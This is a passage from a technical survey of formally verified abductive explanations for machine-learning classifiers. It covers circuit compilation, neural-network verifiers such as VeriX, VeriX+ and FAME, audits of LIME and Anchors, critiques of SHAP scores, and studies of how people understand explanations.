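The factors P(v | s) cannot be negative, so if no difference in square brackets is positive, the sum cannot be positive for any v, and class i cannot win. The program can then skip every combination of the remaining features.

Zhang and Darwiche tested this on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, allowing four hours for each. The new method finished 492 and the previous one finished 166. They also compared the two on four harder problems from earlier work, each of which uses the same 22 yes/no features to predict a different variable:

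| Variable to predict | Nodes, previous method | Seconds, previous method | Nodes, new method | Seconds, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 47 | 11,708 | 5 | 12 |
| CNBG | 2,893 | 24,374 | 2,453 | 30 |
| MDA | 5,454 | 26,614 | 2,894 | 1,936 |
| VKE | 2,107 | 27,495 | 1,725 | 262 |

The circuits have far fewer nodes than there are possible inputs (4,194,304). For CNBG, a circuit of 2,453 nodes describes a class with 1,719,892 members. Build time is a poor guide to circuit size, since the previous method took more than three hours to produce a circuit of 47 nodes.

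All the timed problems have two classes, because the previous method cannot handle more. Zhang and Darwiche show the multi-class version only on a small example, a classifier with 18 possible inputs that assigns patients to one of three types of a disease. One patient has high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive CT scan, and the classifier chooses type 2. The complete reason is high blood pressure together with either of the other two results.

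With three classes, we can also ask why the patient does not have type 0. The program compiles a formula for "not type 0" and finds explanations for it. Any two of the patient's three results are enough to rule out type 0, so an explanation of this weaker conclusion can leave out blood pressure.

### When compilation pays

Compilation suits a model with a few dozen features that makes many predictions. Suppose a solver would take 0.3 seconds to explain each prediction, and reading an explanation from the compiled circuit takes almost no time. The new method compiled CNBG in 30 seconds, so compilation would save time overall after about 100 predictions. With the previous method, it would have taken more than 81,000. A retrained model has to be compiled again, which restarts the count.

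Compilation can also be worthwhile for a single prediction if the question is about all its explanations, as in Lisa's case. A solver can also list them, using hitting sets, but a compiled circuit can represent them all even when there are too many to list.

Finding one explanation of one prediction often doesn't require compiling the model. A naive Bayes classifier is linear once we take logarithms of its probabilities, so sorting the features by their gains finds a smallest explanation in a fraction of a second, even though compiling the classifier is NP-hard. The nine-vote result for the Republican did not require a diagram, but counting the 30 explanations is much easier with one.

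Ignatiev and colleagues object that a compiled model can be exponentially large in the worst case. A solver avoids this exponential growth because it works from the model formula, which grows only in proportion to the network. It may still be slow, but it only has to search for counterexamples to the sets of features it tests, not represent the model's behavior on every input. For ReLU networks with hundreds of numerical inputs, solving for each instance is usually more realistic.

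## Explaining larger neural networks

The deletion algorithm returns a prime implicant only if the solver answers every query. For a network with thousands of hidden units, many queries would take too long. Researchers therefore accept weaker guarantees, using verifiers that sometimes return "unknown" and considering only inputs close to the instance.

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network's prediction stays the same for every input in a given region. It is sound if it never certifies a region that contains a counterexample, and complete if it always reaches an answer.

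### When the verifier answers "unknown"

Gomes and colleagues use a small network that shows how an "unknown" comes about. It has two features, x1 from 0 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.5:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- o1 = h1 + h2
- o2 = h1 − h2

The network predicts the first class if o1 > o2. This happens exactly when x1 > x2, since otherwise h2 is zero and the outputs tie. A tie counts here as a changed prediction. For the instance x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.2, fixing x1 guarantees the first class because x2 never exceeds 0.5. Fixing only x2 does not, because x1 could be 0.1, which would produce a tie. So {x1 = 0.6} is the only abductive explanation.

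Gomes and colleagues check such sets with interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. With x1 fixed at 0.6 and x2 free, it gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| h2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| o1 | 0.9 to 1.5 | always 1.2 |
| o2 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The lower limit for o1 is below the upper limit for o2, so the answer is "unknown". The calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, although any change in x2 raises one by as much as it lowers the other. A program that used only this check would keep x2 and return {x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.2}, which is an implicant of F → E but not a prime one.

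In effect, the program uses a weaker formula F′, which allows everything F allows and more. As with a model formula that allows too much by mistake, the explanation still guarantees the prediction but may not be minimal. Every implicant of F′ → E is also an implicant of F → E, but one that is prime for F′ → E may not be prime for F → E.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, prove that a sound verifier is enough to ensure that the deletion algorithm's final set guarantees the prediction, but that subset-minimality also requires the verifier to be complete.

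A feature that the algorithm kept because of a concrete counterexample is still necessary in the final set, so only features it kept after an "unknown" result might be redundant.

How much redundancy this causes depends on the queries. Wu and colleagues compared a complete verifier with DeepPoly, a faster method that only computes bounds. On MNIST digits, switching to DeepPoly increased the average explanation from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, the average explanation grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels, and the time hardly changed. Each free pixel could change by 5% of its range on the digits but only 0.5% on the signs, and bounds are more accurate for small changes.

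### Explanations that hold only near the instance

The other concession, reflected in those percentages, is that Wu and colleagues let each free feature move by at most ε from its value in the instance. This limit adds a domain constraint D to the model formula, as in the treatment of impossible inputs, but here the excluded inputs can occur. The explanations are the prime implicants of (D and F) → E that match the instance, and they guarantee the prediction only within the region D allows.

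For the small network and the instance (0.6, 0.2), the explanations change with ε:

| ε | Abductive explanations within the region |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | The empty set |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.4 | {x1 = 0.6} and {x2 = 0.2} |
| 0.4 or more | {x1 = 0.6} |

In the middle row, {x2 = 0.2} is a correct explanation for the region, because x1 stays above 0.2 there. Someone who treated it as a general explanation would be wrong about every input where x1 is 0.2 or less.

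The empty set in the top row means that no change within the region affects the prediction. Wu and colleagues treat this case as having no valid explanation and suggest a larger ε. With a very large ε, few pixels can vary without changing the prediction, so the explanation covers most of the image. For one handwritten 0, every pixel was irrelevant at an ε of 1%, and the set of irrelevant pixels shrank steadily as they raised ε to 100%. They leave the choice of ε to the user.

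An explanation's length therefore means little without its ε. The 2019 MNIST explanations averaged about 501 pixels and held for any values of the free pixels. Wu and colleagues report 180.6 pixels, but for a much weaker claim and different networks.

### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX, Wu and colleagues' tool, runs the deletion algorithm within such a region. To choose the order in which to test pixels, it sets each one to zero or inverts it, and records how far the network's score for the predicted class falls. It then tries to drop the pixels whose change lowered the score least first. On the digits, explanations averaged 180.6 pixels with this order and 294.2 with random orders. On the traffic signs the reduction was smaller, from 383.5 to 357.0.

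Each pixel that VeriX keeps after a completed query comes with a counterexample, which gives information that the set of pixels alone does not. For a handwritten 1, the counterexamples show which pixels rule out an 8, which rule out a 5 and which rule out a 2. Many of these pixels are in the background, as in the 2019 explanations.

The same thing happened with a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centerline, using camera images of 27 × 54 pixels. The explanations included the painted line, but for some images they also included a patch of bare ground at the bottom, because the absence of a line there also affects the estimate.

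Wu and colleagues also report that all of VeriX's explanations were robust, whereas only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits were robust to 1,000 changes each. This comparison overstates VeriX's advantage because they tested Anchors by overlaying other images from the dataset, which can change a pixel completely, while the guarantee for VeriX covers changes of at most 5%.

VeriX+, which followed in 2024, reduces the number of queries. It tries to drop half of the untested pixels at once. If the verifier does not certify this, VeriX+ splits that half and tries again. With a complete verifier, the result is the same as dropping pixels one by one, because any group that can be dropped together can also be dropped one pixel at a time. VeriX+ also tests pixels in a new order. It computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when each pixel varies alone, and starts with the pixels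 for which this bound is highest.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* compares the two search methods using the same verifier and order. On a network with two hidden layers of ten units, searching by halves cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds for digits, whose explanations had about 71 pixels, and from 518 to 345 seconds for traffic signs, whose explanations had about 352. As with QuickXplain, the saving was larger for the shorter explanations.

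### Simplifying the network

Another way to make queries faster is to run them on a smaller network. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges hidden units to build an abstract network whose range of possible outputs includes everything the original could produce. The abstract network serves as F′, so any set that guarantees the prediction on it also guarantees the prediction on the original. If the abstract network is too coarse to answer a query, the program splits some of the merged units and retries. The splitting can continue until the original network is restored, so the method can still reach a subset-minimal explanation.

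FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, keeps the network but replaces its behavior with linear bounds, and uses them to free many features at once. Testing each feature separately does not justify freeing them together. In the five-feature example, we can free either a or c from the full instance, but if we free both, the remaining set {b, d, e} no longer guarantees a positive prediction.

FAME therefore needs a test that covers joint changes. For each rival class i, a method called CROWN produces a linear function of the input that is never lower than the rival's score minus the predicted class's score, anywhere in the region. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the instance, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that it can rise when feature j varies. A group A of features can vary together without changing the prediction if, for every rival i:

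*bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all features j in A) < 0*

Because the function is linear, the effects of the features simply add up, so the sum covers every combination of changes. (Boumazouza and colleagues write "≤ 0", which would let a tie through.)

Each rival thus has a budget, −bᵢ, and each feature uses up part of it. One of their examples has two rivals and three features:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
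|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| j2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| j3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME takes the features in order of their largest share. It frees j3 and then j1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing j2 as well would bring the first total to 12, so j2 stays fixed. Finding the largest group of features that can be freed is a knapsack problem, which is hard in general. In a single round, an exact solver took roughly 9 to 13 times as long as this greedy rule and shortened the explanations by only six to nine features on average.

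The bounds are loose if every feature can vary, and may then leave no budget. FAME therefore computes them for inputs that differ from the instance in at most m features. This is safe as long as it frees no more than m features in that round. It then computes new bounds that let the freed features vary along with up to m others, and repeats until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time.

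The result is minimal only relative to the bounds. To get a subset-minimal explanation, FAME can run a quick search for counterexamples and then pass its result to VeriX+. Fixing several features at once is safe, unlike freeing several at once, because every feature that can alter the prediction when changed together with those already freed must stay in the explanation.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared these versions with VeriX+ on four image classifiers, with ε at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time:

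| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 in 13.9 s | 225.1 in 8.8 s | 224.4 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 in 56.7 s | 122.1 in 5.6 s | 113.5 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 in 56.2 s | 332.7 in 5.3 s | 332.7 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 in 185.0 s | 322.4 in 7.4 s | 322.4 in 138.1 s |

Used alone, FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times as fast on the last. Its explanations were also shorter on three of the four, even though only VeriX+ guarantees subset-minimal explanations. This is possible because a subset-minimal explanation can be much longer than the shortest possible one.

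The paper describes the explanations as consistently smaller, but they were longer on the fully connected network for signs. For that network, it also reports only 243 features after a single round, although further rounds should free more features. The averages may cover different images.

These four networks are small, with about 20 ReLU units in their fully connected layers. A harder test was ResNet-2B, a network with two residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) that classifies the color photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With ε at 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds raised this average to 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful GPU.

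The paper reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which adds the one-by-one tests, and does not explain the drop. The explanations fix between about half and three-quarters of the image, depending on which figure is right, when the changes allowed are ones a person could barely see.

### Faster queries with the same guarantee

Two 2026 papers speed up the original method of Ignatiev and colleagues, and the explanations are still prime implicants for the whole input space.

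Gomes and colleagues try interval arithmetic first and call a mixed-integer solver only if the result is "unknown". The intervals can still simplify the solver's problem. In the small network with x1 fixed at 0.6, the weighted sums of both units are always positive, so the program can delete their 0-or-1 sign variables from the encoding. The solver then has only linear equations and quickly establishes that o1 is 1.2 and that x2 can be dropped from the explanation.

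On a network with six layers of 12 units that recognizes digits from 64 features, the new method cut the time for 180 explanations by about 89%, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For 20 MNIST images and six layers of eight units, the time fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. The solver took only 0.13 of those 2,513 seconds, and nearly all the rest went to computing bounds and rewriting constraints. This overhead made the new method slower on eight of the 14 networks tested, mostly the smaller ones.

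*Slice and Explain* divides the input space instead. It halves the range of up to three features, which gives up to eight slices, and simplifies the network's constraints separately for each slice. A set of values guarantees the prediction for the whole space exactly when it does so in every slice. The program therefore keeps a feature if dropping it breaks the guarantee in even one slice. The resulting explanations still guarantee the prediction and are still minimal.

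The small network shows why slices help. With x1 fixed at 0.6, interval arithmetic could not certify the full range of x2. If we cut that range at 0.35, o1 is at least 1.05 in both slices, while o2 is at most 0.7 in one and 1.0 in the other, so interval arithmetic certifies both.

With four hidden layers of 16 units, three cuts reduced the time by 40.46% on a heart disease dataset and 37.20% on a credit dataset, but increased it by 19% on a dataset about cars. With two hidden layers, slicing increased the time on all five datasets. The features to cut were chosen at random, so a better choice might help.

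### When most queries time out

On much larger networks, the verifier may never determine whether a feature is necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations* tests a seven-layer network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, allowing 60 seconds per query. In the usual procedure, the program permanently fixes a pixel when its query times out. The free region then stays close to what the verifier can certify, where counterexamples are hard to find. The program found no counterexamples for the images tested, so any of the pixels it kept might have been redundant.

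The paper's alternative is to mark such a pixel as unknown but let it vary in later queries. The free region then grows until counterexamples turn up quickly. These are averages over three images from each dataset, with ε at 0.25 for digits and 16/255 for photographs:

| Images | Procedure | Pixels kept | With a counterexample | Unknown | Hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Usual | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 4.0 |
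| Digits | Alternative | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 1.2 |
| Photographs | Usual | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 7.1 |
| Photographs | Alternative | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 1.8 |

These counterexamples prove less than those of the ordinary deletion algorithm, because they may also change unknown pixels. Let C be the set of pixels that have a counterexample. No proper subset of C guarantees the prediction, so C is a prime implicant for the region if it guarantees the prediction, which the verifier could not determine. C and the unknown pixels together are an implicant, but it might be possible to drop some of them, including pixels in C.

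The paper also introduces an algorithm, FaVeX, that reuses work between queries. It starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search, and varies only the newly freed pixel. On networks with 20 and 100 hidden units, FaVeX was up to 13 and 16 times as fast as earlier methods, respectively.

### The largest networks so far

What can be guaranteed depends heavily on the size of the network:

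| Result | Inputs covered | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Prime implicant | The whole input space | 48 units for MNIST images, 96 for a dataset with 60 features (Gomes and colleagues) |
| Prime implicant | A small region | About 20 to 60 ReLUs, by the estimate in *Faster Verified Explanations* |
| Implicant, perhaps not prime | A small region | About 230,000 ReLUs (*Faster Verified Explanations*) |

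Even the last row is a favorable case, because the network's designers trained it to be easy to verify. An ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder. The largest open-weight language models have a trillion parameters or more, roughly 60,000 times as many as the network in the last row.

Language models are difficult to explain because of their architecture as well as their size. They are transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values together, so the exact encoding for ReLU networks does not apply to them. The nearest precedent is 2021 work by La Malfa and others on much smaller text classifiers. According to Wu and colleagues, La Malfa and others limited the region by allowing each word to change only to one of its k closest alternatives. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide abductive explanations with a proven guarantee for a transformer language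 model.

One way to explain larger networks is to change the literals. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images. A large network first turns each part into a list of numbers, and the classifier measures the distance between this list and each prototype's list. An explanation fixes some of these distances instead of pixel values.

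Fixing one distance also limits others. If two prototypes are 5 units apart and part of the image is 1 unit from the first, that part must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. The program adds distances to the explanation until these limits ensure that the predicted class wins, then removes any that are unnecessary. It does this without using a solver or encoding the large network.

These explanations resemble {h1}, the prime implicant of F → y that we rejected in the five-feature example because h1 is a hidden unit. They guarantee the prediction from values inside the network, but do not establish which pixels produced those values. How useful they are depends on how well a person can recognize what a prototype has in common with the image.

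## Checking an explanation and judging its worth

We can check a proposed explanation against the definition without knowing how anyone produced it. If it consists of k of the instance's literals, the check takes at most k + 1 entailment queries:

- The first query asks whether the k literals, together with F, entail E. If not, the solver returns a counterexample.
- If they do, we remove each literal in turn and ask whether the other k − 1 are still enough. The set is subset-minimal if the answer is no every time.

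Twenty queries are enough to check all 1,048,575 proper subsets of a set of 20 literals. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that this follows from monotonicity, the same property that lets the deletion algorithm finish in one pass.

These are the results for three sets in the five-feature example:

| Set | Is it enough? | Can we drop a literal? | Verdict |
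|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | Yes | No: an input with only a true, or only b true, gets a negative prediction | Abductive explanation |
| {a, b, c} | Yes | Yes, c | Guarantees the prediction, but is not minimal |
| {a, c} | No: an input with only a and c true gets a negative prediction | Not tested | Not an explanation |

The failure of {a, c} is serious because someone given it as an explanation could meet another person with both features and the opposite result. The failure of {a, b, c} is milder because the guarantee is true but c adds nothing to it. c is still relevant to the prediction, since it also belongs to {c, d, e}. These checks do not show that {a, b} is a smallest explanation, which requires a separate certificate.

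We can check a counterexample by running it through the real classifier and seeing the prediction change, but to accept the answer "no counterexample" we have to trust the solver and F. Many SAT solvers can produce a proof that a separate program can check, but the proof is about F, so checking it cannot reveal an encoding mistake or a rounding error in the real model. Marques-Silva reported in 2024 that work on certifying explanations had covered only monotone classifiers.

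### Auditing LIME and Anchors

The same checks work for explainers that don't use the model's internals, provided the auditor can write the model as a formula. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied them to boosted trees. In their small example, the model sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one question per tree, and predicts the class with the highest score.

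| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins, although none of the model's trees tests for hair or teeth. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail.

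To repair an explanation that fails the first query, we run the deletion algorithm but try to remove the features outside the explanation first, so that more of the original survives. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation is {no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail}, which keeps two of the four original literals. The result is not always the closest correct explanation. If we repair {a, c} in the five-feature example and try to remove b first, we get {c, d, e}, although {a, b} would have required fewer changes.

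For the main test, the researchers trained models with 50 trees per class on five datasets and checked an explanation of the prediction for every distinct record:

| Dataset | Records | LIME: not enough | LIME: enough but redundant | Anchors: not enough | Anchors: enough but redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 80.5% | 1.6% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
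| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

Anchors and LIME failed for different reasons. Anchors' explanations were usually too short. On the German credit data, they had 2.2 features on average, while the smallest correct explanations had 6.3. LIME needs to be given the number of features to return, so the researchers used the length of a subset-minimal explanation they had already computed. Its failures therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong features. Both explainers did much better on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the prediction.

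On four of the datasets, the first query in checking an explanation took less time on average than Anchors had taken to produce it. The exception was German credit, where the query averaged 1.33 seconds and Anchors averaged 0.39.

The 2019 study did not test SHAP, another widely used explainer, which scores each feature. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states that SHAP and LIME gave results similar to those of Anchors when researchers treated their output as a selection of features.

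Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the problem with a story about two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank approves one and refuses the other, but gives both the same reasons: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. Correct explanations of opposite decisions can never be the same. If an explanation of an approval and one of a refusal did not conflict on any feature, some input would match both, and the classifier would have to both approve and refuse it. Two applicants could therefore discover a faulty explainer by comparing the reasons they were given.

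Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add that similar situations have occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7%. This matches the figure for Anchors on the German credit data, which is the share of explanations with a counterexample anywhere in the input space. The toad was a real record, but a counterexample counted this way need not be a real applicant, and many may be inputs that cannot occur.

### SHAP scores and relevance

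A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature can still get a nonzero SHAP score, and a relevant one can get a score of zero.

SHAP starts from the model's average output when only some features are fixed. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. With n features, the score of feature i is:

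*Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. It gives the average change in v when we fix feature i, over all the orders in which we could fix the features one by one.

Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. In the instance, both features are 1 and the output is 1. Fixing x1 guarantees this output and fixing x2 does not, so {x1 = 1} is the only abductive explanation. These are the average outputs:

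| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing x1 first raises the average by 1/4 and fixing it after x2 lowers the average by 1/4, so x1 gets a score of 0. Fixing x2 first raises the average by 1/2 and fixing it after x1 changes nothing, so x2 gets 1/4. The irrelevant feature x2 therefore scores higher than x1, the only relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues obtain the same pattern with a continuous model, so the pattern does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

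They also give a classifier with three features and classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, in which the only relevant feature again scores zero. This score depends on the numbering, and becomes 0.28 if we renumber the classes 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the classifier still makes the same distinctions. Averaging class numbers makes little sense if the classes are, say, species. Applying SHAP to the score or probability of one class avoids this particular problem.

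SHAP scores can still disagree with relevance. Consider a majority vote over a, b and c, in which a and b are true and c is false. The only abductive explanation is {a, b}, so c is irrelevant. If we count a positive result as 1 and a negative one as 0, the SHAP scores are 1/3 for both a and b and −1/6 for c, so c has a nonzero score despite being irrelevant.

A defender of SHAP can say that −1/6 is a sensible score because c voted against the result. On this view, SHAP measures how each value moves the average output, not which values guarantee the prediction, so the two measures need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answer that altering a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature, because a minimal set of changes that alters it contains only relevant features. In the majority vote, changing a or b alone is enough, and changing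 c does not help.

This answer shows that c is useless for changing the result, but it doesn't show that c's score is wrong as a measure of average influence. The zero in the two-feature model is more troubling in practice, because someone who reads it as "unimportant" would dismiss the only feature that can change the output.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the formula but setting v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the majority vote, a and b get 1/2 each and c gets 0. In the five-feature example, a and b get 0.3 each, while c, d and e get about 0.13 each because the credit for their longer explanation is split among more features.

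They compared the two scores' feature rankings using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of digits to 0.84 on the iris data. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the iris data. Their program tested whether a set of features was sufficient only on the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so its scores are not guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

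### Bugs in formal explainers

Software that is claimed to produce correct explanations also needs checking. PyXAI is a Python library for explaining tree-based models. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues state that its explanations are faithful because it computes them from the model itself. In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva tested its output against the definitions. They separately counted the explanations that did not guarantee the prediction and those that did but were not minimal.

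In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers accepted that the library had mishandled ties in random forests with two classes, which sometimes produced incorrect explanations, and said they had fixed this. Their *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1. Ties also caused the error in the formula for random forests that Audemard, Bellart and colleagues published in 2021, so ties are a natural case to test first.

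The developers attribute most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "A > 5", instead of the instance's exact values. In their example, A is a patient's age, B is whether the patient has had a certain vaccine, and a forest approves a medicine if either of these holds:

- A is over 5 and not over 30
- A is over 5 and B is false

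For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the only explanation that uses exact values is {A = 25}. PyXAI finds two explanations, one for each line. The testers counted the second as redundant because it mentions B when age alone is enough. It would fail Ji and Darwiche's definition for the same reason. The developers reply that the second explanation covers patients over 30 and the first does not. They add that "over 5" would alert a doctor who knows that children should not take the medicine, but "aged 25" would not.

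This part of the dispute is about what to compute, so no solver can settle it. The developers also say the testers left out the rules that connect the conditions, such as the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5. A fair test has to use the same literals and domain constraints as the program it tests.

### When there are several explanations

An explanation can pass every check and still be only one of many, and the user may not know how the program chose it. One remedy is to choose deliberately, by setting the order in which features are deleted or by giving them weights. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues argue that a person who gets only one explanation should get the one that applies most broadly, since it is the most likely to seem sensible. In the five-feature example, this would be {a, b}, which covers eight inputs, while {c, d,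 e} covers four.

Another remedy is to examine a feature's role across all the explanations. Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it occurs in every one. A single query tests this, because a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction.

Relevance is harder to test. To prove that a feature is relevant, we need a set that guarantees the prediction but no longer does once we remove the feature. Every explanation inside that set must then contain the feature. In the earlier example, where the explanations are {sex, age} and {income}, the set {sex, age} guarantees the decision and {age} does not. Two queries therefore prove that sex is relevant, even if the bank's program always reports {income}.

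Proving that sex is irrelevant means ruling out every such set. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotone classifiers, for which finding one explanation is easy. For neural networks and tree ensembles, they place the problem in Σ₂ᵖ. An applicant who suspects discrimination may get proof quickly if the program happens to find the right set, but proving that sex is irrelevant can take far longer.

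### Length and understanding

When a full guarantee takes too many features, the usual remedy is a probabilistic explanation, but how much shorter it is depends on the classifier. In the majority vote over 21 features, 11 features guarantee a positive result, while six make it 94% likely if each free feature is true half the time, independently of the others. In the five-feature example, any set of features that does not guarantee a positive prediction gives one at most 75% of the time, so a threshold of 80% does not shorten the explanation.

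These probabilities depend on an assumed distribution and take a lot of computation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it impractical to compute the smallest such sets exactly for most models, though a relaxed version takes polynomial time for decision trees.

Most evidence on how much information people can use in an explanation comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and others in which participants were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of a scheduling decision; 64% found an explanation with two reasons easier than one with three, and 81% found it easier than one with four. Most of the explanations in the 2019 audit are short enough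 by these standards, with averages between 1.4 and 9.0 features, but the digit explanations, with about 501 pixels, are too long.

The form of the explanation may also matter. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that people should find reasons that were necessary for a prediction more useful than sufficient ones, because the necessary reasons are fewer and shorter. In its main example, one necessary reason replaces eight sufficient ones. But some predictions have no necessary reason, and the argument relies on general findings about human preferences, not on a test comparing the two kinds.

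People may fail to understand even a correct explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that scored its features. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

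Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites studies that found no correlation between the trust that explanations inspired and the AI's performance. None of these experiments tested abductive explanations of a classifier, so it is not yet known whether a proven guarantee helps people more than a plausible guess.

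### Causes and mistakes

In the five-feature example, {a, b} guarantees the positive prediction, but changing a to false would not alter it, because c, d and e keep h2 true. Feature a therefore belongs to a sufficient set even though the prediction did not depend on it. The explanation also does not show which hidden unit contributed more to the output. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) points out that the definition of an abductive explanation leaves the relevant set of contexts implicit. A causal account has to specify which alternative situations count, and investigating how the network works internally would require intervening on its hidden units.

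An explanation can also be correct when the prediction it explains is wrong. The repaired explanation for the pit viper includes "no legs", but the model tests only whether an animal has six legs, so the same guarantee holds for animals with four. A newt has four legs, a tail and a backbone, and no feathers, milk or fins. The model must therefore classify it as a reptile, although it is an amphibian. The explanation of that prediction would pass every check, and anyone who knows that newts are amphibians could use it to find the model's mistake.
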